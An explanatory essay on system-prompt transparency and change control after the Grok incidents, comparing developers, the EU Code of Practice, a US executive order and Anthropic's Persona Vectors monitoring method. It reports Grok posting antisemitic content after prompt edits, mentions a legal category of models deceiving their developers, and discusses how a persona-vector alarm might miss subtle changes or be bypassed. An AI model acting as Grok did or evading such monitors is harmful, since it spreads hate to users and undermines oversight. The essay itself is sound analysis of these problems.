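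Meta promised in its framework to publish a description of how it intends its most advanced models to behave, including their honesty, refusals and values, and then to report how closely the models follow it. It had not published the description when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Such a document could help outsiders notice a bad system-prompt edit, because they could point to a stated rule that the chatbot was breaking, but it would not stop anyone from making the edit.

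Microsoft's reaction to Grok is well documented. It tested Grok 4 before offering it to customers and later attached its own safety prompt. Because those precautions were for another company's model, they don't show whether Microsoft reviewed how it edits the prompts of its own assistant, Copilot, and the institute does not grade Microsoft.

I think most security engineers would read little into this silence, because a company that discovered one employee could rewrite its chatbot's instructions would want to fix the problem quietly. It would often have no duty to tell anyone. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

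The companies may also talk privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the firms that agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The forum reported in February 2026 that its members had shared information, but did not say which firms had done so or what they had shared. The agreement covers flaws, threats and capabilities relevant to national security and public safety, such as help with weapons or advanced cyberattacks. It would not cover a chatbot's politics, though a warning about access to system prompts might narrowly qualify as a "flaw".

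### Which developers publish their prompts

The Future of Life Institute compared companies' openness about system prompts in July 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. The table shows what it found for Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude website and mobile apps | Same | Same |
| xAI | Grok, on GitHub | Several Grok products | Same; last update December 2025 |
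| OpenAI | None | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | None | None | None |
| Meta | None for its own service | None | None |

In July 2025 the institute noted that Meta let people download its leading model, so anyone running a copy could write their own prompt. That caveat is missing from the 2026 edition, which assesses a newer model, Muse Spark.

The institute assessed seven companies in July 2025, eight that November and nine in July 2026. Each time, only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts of their deployed chatbots. As of June 2026, no other graded company had responded to the Grok incidents by publishing its prompts.

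The Future of Life Institute's comparison is too favorable to xAI. In 2026 the institute still wrote that the company "regularly releases" its prompts, though the date it gave for the last update was about six months earlier. The GitHub page gives November 2025 as the date of the last update. The institute's entry on xAI's prompts mentions the February and May 2025 incidents but not the one in July, when, by xAI's own account, Grok received instructions that were missing from the published files.

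### The European Code of Practice

Some companies may have disclosed more to regulators than to the public. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A company that signs its Safety and Security chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each of its most advanced models. Measure 7.1, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, requires this report to describe how the company intends the model to behave, including "providing the system prompt".

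Grok did not prompt this rule. Independent experts had drafted the Code through a long consultation, and it came out on 10 July 2025, only two days after the bot praised Hitler.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, while Meta declined. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, a plan it announced on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It must therefore show another way that it meets the AI Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Skipping the transparency chapter did not let xAI keep its prompts to itself, because Measure 7.1, which covers them, is in the chapter it signed.

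The EU's AI Code of Practice mentions "the system prompt" as if each model had only one, but xAI uses different prompts for Grok's app, the bot on X and business customers. Alan Chan, a researcher at the nonprofit AI policy institute GovAI, argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) that a company must supply the prompt for each of its own products that uses the model.

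He has two main reasons. First, the AI Office needs the prompts to judge whether a company's safeguards suit the risks, and different prompts can contain different safeguards. The Grok 4 chat prompt, for instance, told the model to take a non-partisan view when a user tried to force a partisan answer, while the version for business customers did not. Second, the Code says companies should consider the software around a model, because that software affects how well safeguards work.

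This reading is sensible, but it is one researcher's interpretation, not legal advice. If the AI Office read the Code more narrowly, it might receive the prompt for the Grok app but not the one for the bot on X.

Chan is also the only writer on these rules who directly uses the Grok incidents. He points out that the prompt a company submits must match the one it is using, and cites "the Grok 4 antisemitism incident" as a case where an unauthorised change could have made them differ. He gets two details slightly wrong, since the bot was running on Grok 3 and xAI blamed the July incident on a faulty software update, not an unauthorised edit, but these mistakes don't undermine his point. He suggests that the AI Office ask companies whether their submitted prompts are current, compare them with prompts that users have extracted, and request documents on how the companies prevent unauthorised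 changes.

Chan's last suggestion comes closest to a review of change controls. He argues that these controls could count as safety measures because someone could remove an instruction not to help with weapons, and that companies would then have to document them if the AI Office asked. He adds the caveat "if they exist", and the Code does not clearly require them.

The Code would have been too slow to catch either Grok incident. A company has five business days after internally approving an updated Model Report to send it to the AI Office (European Commission, 2025), and the July update was live for only 16 hours. An unauthorised edit might not appear in a report at all, because the person who made it is unlikely to file one.

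The Code could be more useful after a serious incident, when a company must send the AI Office an analysis of the cause, "including the inputs used". Outsiders have lacked that evidence for the replies of 8 July. But a chatbot's antisemitic posts count as a serious incident only if they break EU obligations that protect fundamental rights or cause another listed harm, such as serious damage to someone's health, and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether they do.

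Even then the public might learn little. Companies have to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where this is needed to deal with the most serious risks. OpenAI and Google could therefore be giving their prompts to the AI Office while the Future of Life Institute correctly records that they publish none. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to begin a year later, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a website about the law. It is too early to say how strict the AI Office will be.

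### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed his order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025, fifteen days after Grok praised Hitler, but the order had a different target. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) names diversity, equity and inclusion as the kind of ideology the president wanted to keep out of AI.

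The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Grok's July posts would fail both tests. An agency could also question the neutrality of a prompt that tells a chatbot to distrust the media.

Under the order, a vendor can be open about any ideological judgements in its model by disclosing the system prompt, but it can use specifications, test results or other documents instead. The White House budget office explained how agencies should apply the order in a memo of 11 December 2025, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The minimum a vendor must supply, as GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* lists it, is:

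- a policy on acceptable use
- a card describing the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to send feedback

The list does not include the system prompt, so a company could meet these requirements without showing an agency its prompt or explaining who can edit it.

The order gives companies a reason to produce better documentation. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, treats the order mainly as a set of new disclosure duties. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal procedures. The institute's later comparison shows that none of this made OpenAI, Google or Meta publish their prompts.

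California's transparency law for advanced models would not have required a report on the Grok incidents either, including the one in which the chatbot publicly called itself MechaHitler. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the law requires companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

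### Persona Vectors

Anthropic's main known use of the incident was in research. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, cites Grok in its introduction as a chatbot that began praising Hitler after changes to its system prompt. The paper then describes a way to detect, before a model responds, that a prompt is changing the model's character.

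The method relies on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text. The researchers first choose a trait, such as "evil", sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. They give the model pairs of opposite system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, and ask it the same questions under both. They average the activations for the answers that show the trait, do the same for those that don't, and subtract:

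v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

The result, *v*, is the "persona vector", a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait. To check a new prompt, the researchers measure how far the internal activity points in that direction at the last piece of text before the answer. A high reading suggests the answer will show the trait.

They tested this on two small downloadable models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used system prompts that ranged from strongly discouraging a trait to strongly encouraging it, and also conversations filled with examples of the trait, somewhat like a thread in which Grok had already posted several hateful replies. A separate AI model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait. The correlation between the early readings and these scores was between 0.75 and 0.83, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.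 The readings therefore account for roughly 56 to 69 per cent of the variation in the scores.

That correlation is impressive for a measurement taken before the model answers, but it comes partly from easy cases. The prompts ranged from telling the model to be good to telling it to be evil, and the researchers found weaker correlations among answers to the same kind of prompt. The method is therefore better at catching a blatant change than a subtle one, and would suit the July Grok incident better than the South Africa one. In July, an "evil" reading might have risen as the bot read a hateful thread and instructions to copy its tone. But a prompt that made it talk about South Africa during a conversation about baseball might have left all three readings unchanged.

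The study did not test Grok, and its method, which worked on two small models, may need a lot of adjustment for a large one. A developer could use the method to check each proposed prompt edit for a few unwanted traits, or to watch the live system for a sudden rise in them. The paper does not report that Anthropic does this with Claude's prompts.

*Persona Vectors* examines what a prompt does to a model, not how a company decides which prompt to use, so it is not a review of change controls. An alarm of this kind would not show who wrote an edit or whether anyone approved it, and an employee able to bypass xAI's code review in May might have bypassed the alarm too.
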